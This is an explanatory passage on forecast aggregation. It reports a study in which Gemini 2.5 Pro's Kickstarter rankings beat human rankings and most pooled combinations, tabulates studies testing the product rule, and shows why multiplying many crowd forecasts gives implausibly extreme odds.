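Someone who already knows which source is best might do better to use it alone. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this with 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models, 346 managers and three investors judged which of two projects would raise more, and the researchers turned these judgments into rankings. The ranking from the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual order of funds raised, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best human's ranking had a correlation of 0.45.

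Pooling the two gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Combinations of the top three models, of all 20 models, and of all the humans and models also scored below 0.74. The main exception was the pairing of Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini, which had scored 0.71 alone. Together they reached 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with 30 projects.

The comparison favors the single forecaster, because Csaszar and colleagues knew which model was best only after the projects had closed. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' order of performance correlated at about 0.54 with their order in the first. Models that did well in the first sample therefore tended to do well in the second, but the best model in the first could not be relied on to be the best again. The pooling methods also weighted every ranking equally, so they could not reduce the influence of a weak forecaster.

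### Which studies test the product itself

Few of these studies test the full product rule, with the prior divided out, and the ones that do use little or no real forecasting data:

| Study | Data | Closest rule to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Tammet and colleagues | Simulated | The product rule with the right prior, two sources |
| Kahn | Simulated experts and two medical data sets | The product rule, with a prior estimated from past cases |
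| Peng and colleagues | Real forecasts by language models | The product rule with a guessed prior, two sources |
| Satopää, Baron and colleagues | Real forecasts by people | The extremized geometric pool |
| Metaculus comparisons | Real forecasts by people | The geometric pool, extremized by at most 3 |
| Csaszar and colleagues | Real rankings by people and language models | None, since they pooled rankings and not probabilities |

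The comparison by Peng and colleagues comes closest to a real test, but their guessed prior is a poor substitute for the true one. When two reports agree, the rule returns the same forecast, no matter how separate their evidence is. A proper test would need a prior for each question, such as how often similar events happened in the past or the forecast each source would have given before looking into the question.

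Multiplying forecasts from a large crowd can give results so extreme that there is little need to test it against averaging. Suppose 78 Metaculus forecasters all give an event 60%. With a prior of 50%, the product rule gives odds of about 54 trillion to 1, while extremizing the average by a factor of 1.5 gives 65%. The product would be right only if each forecaster had found separate evidence, but forecasters on a public site can read the same news and see one another's forecasts.
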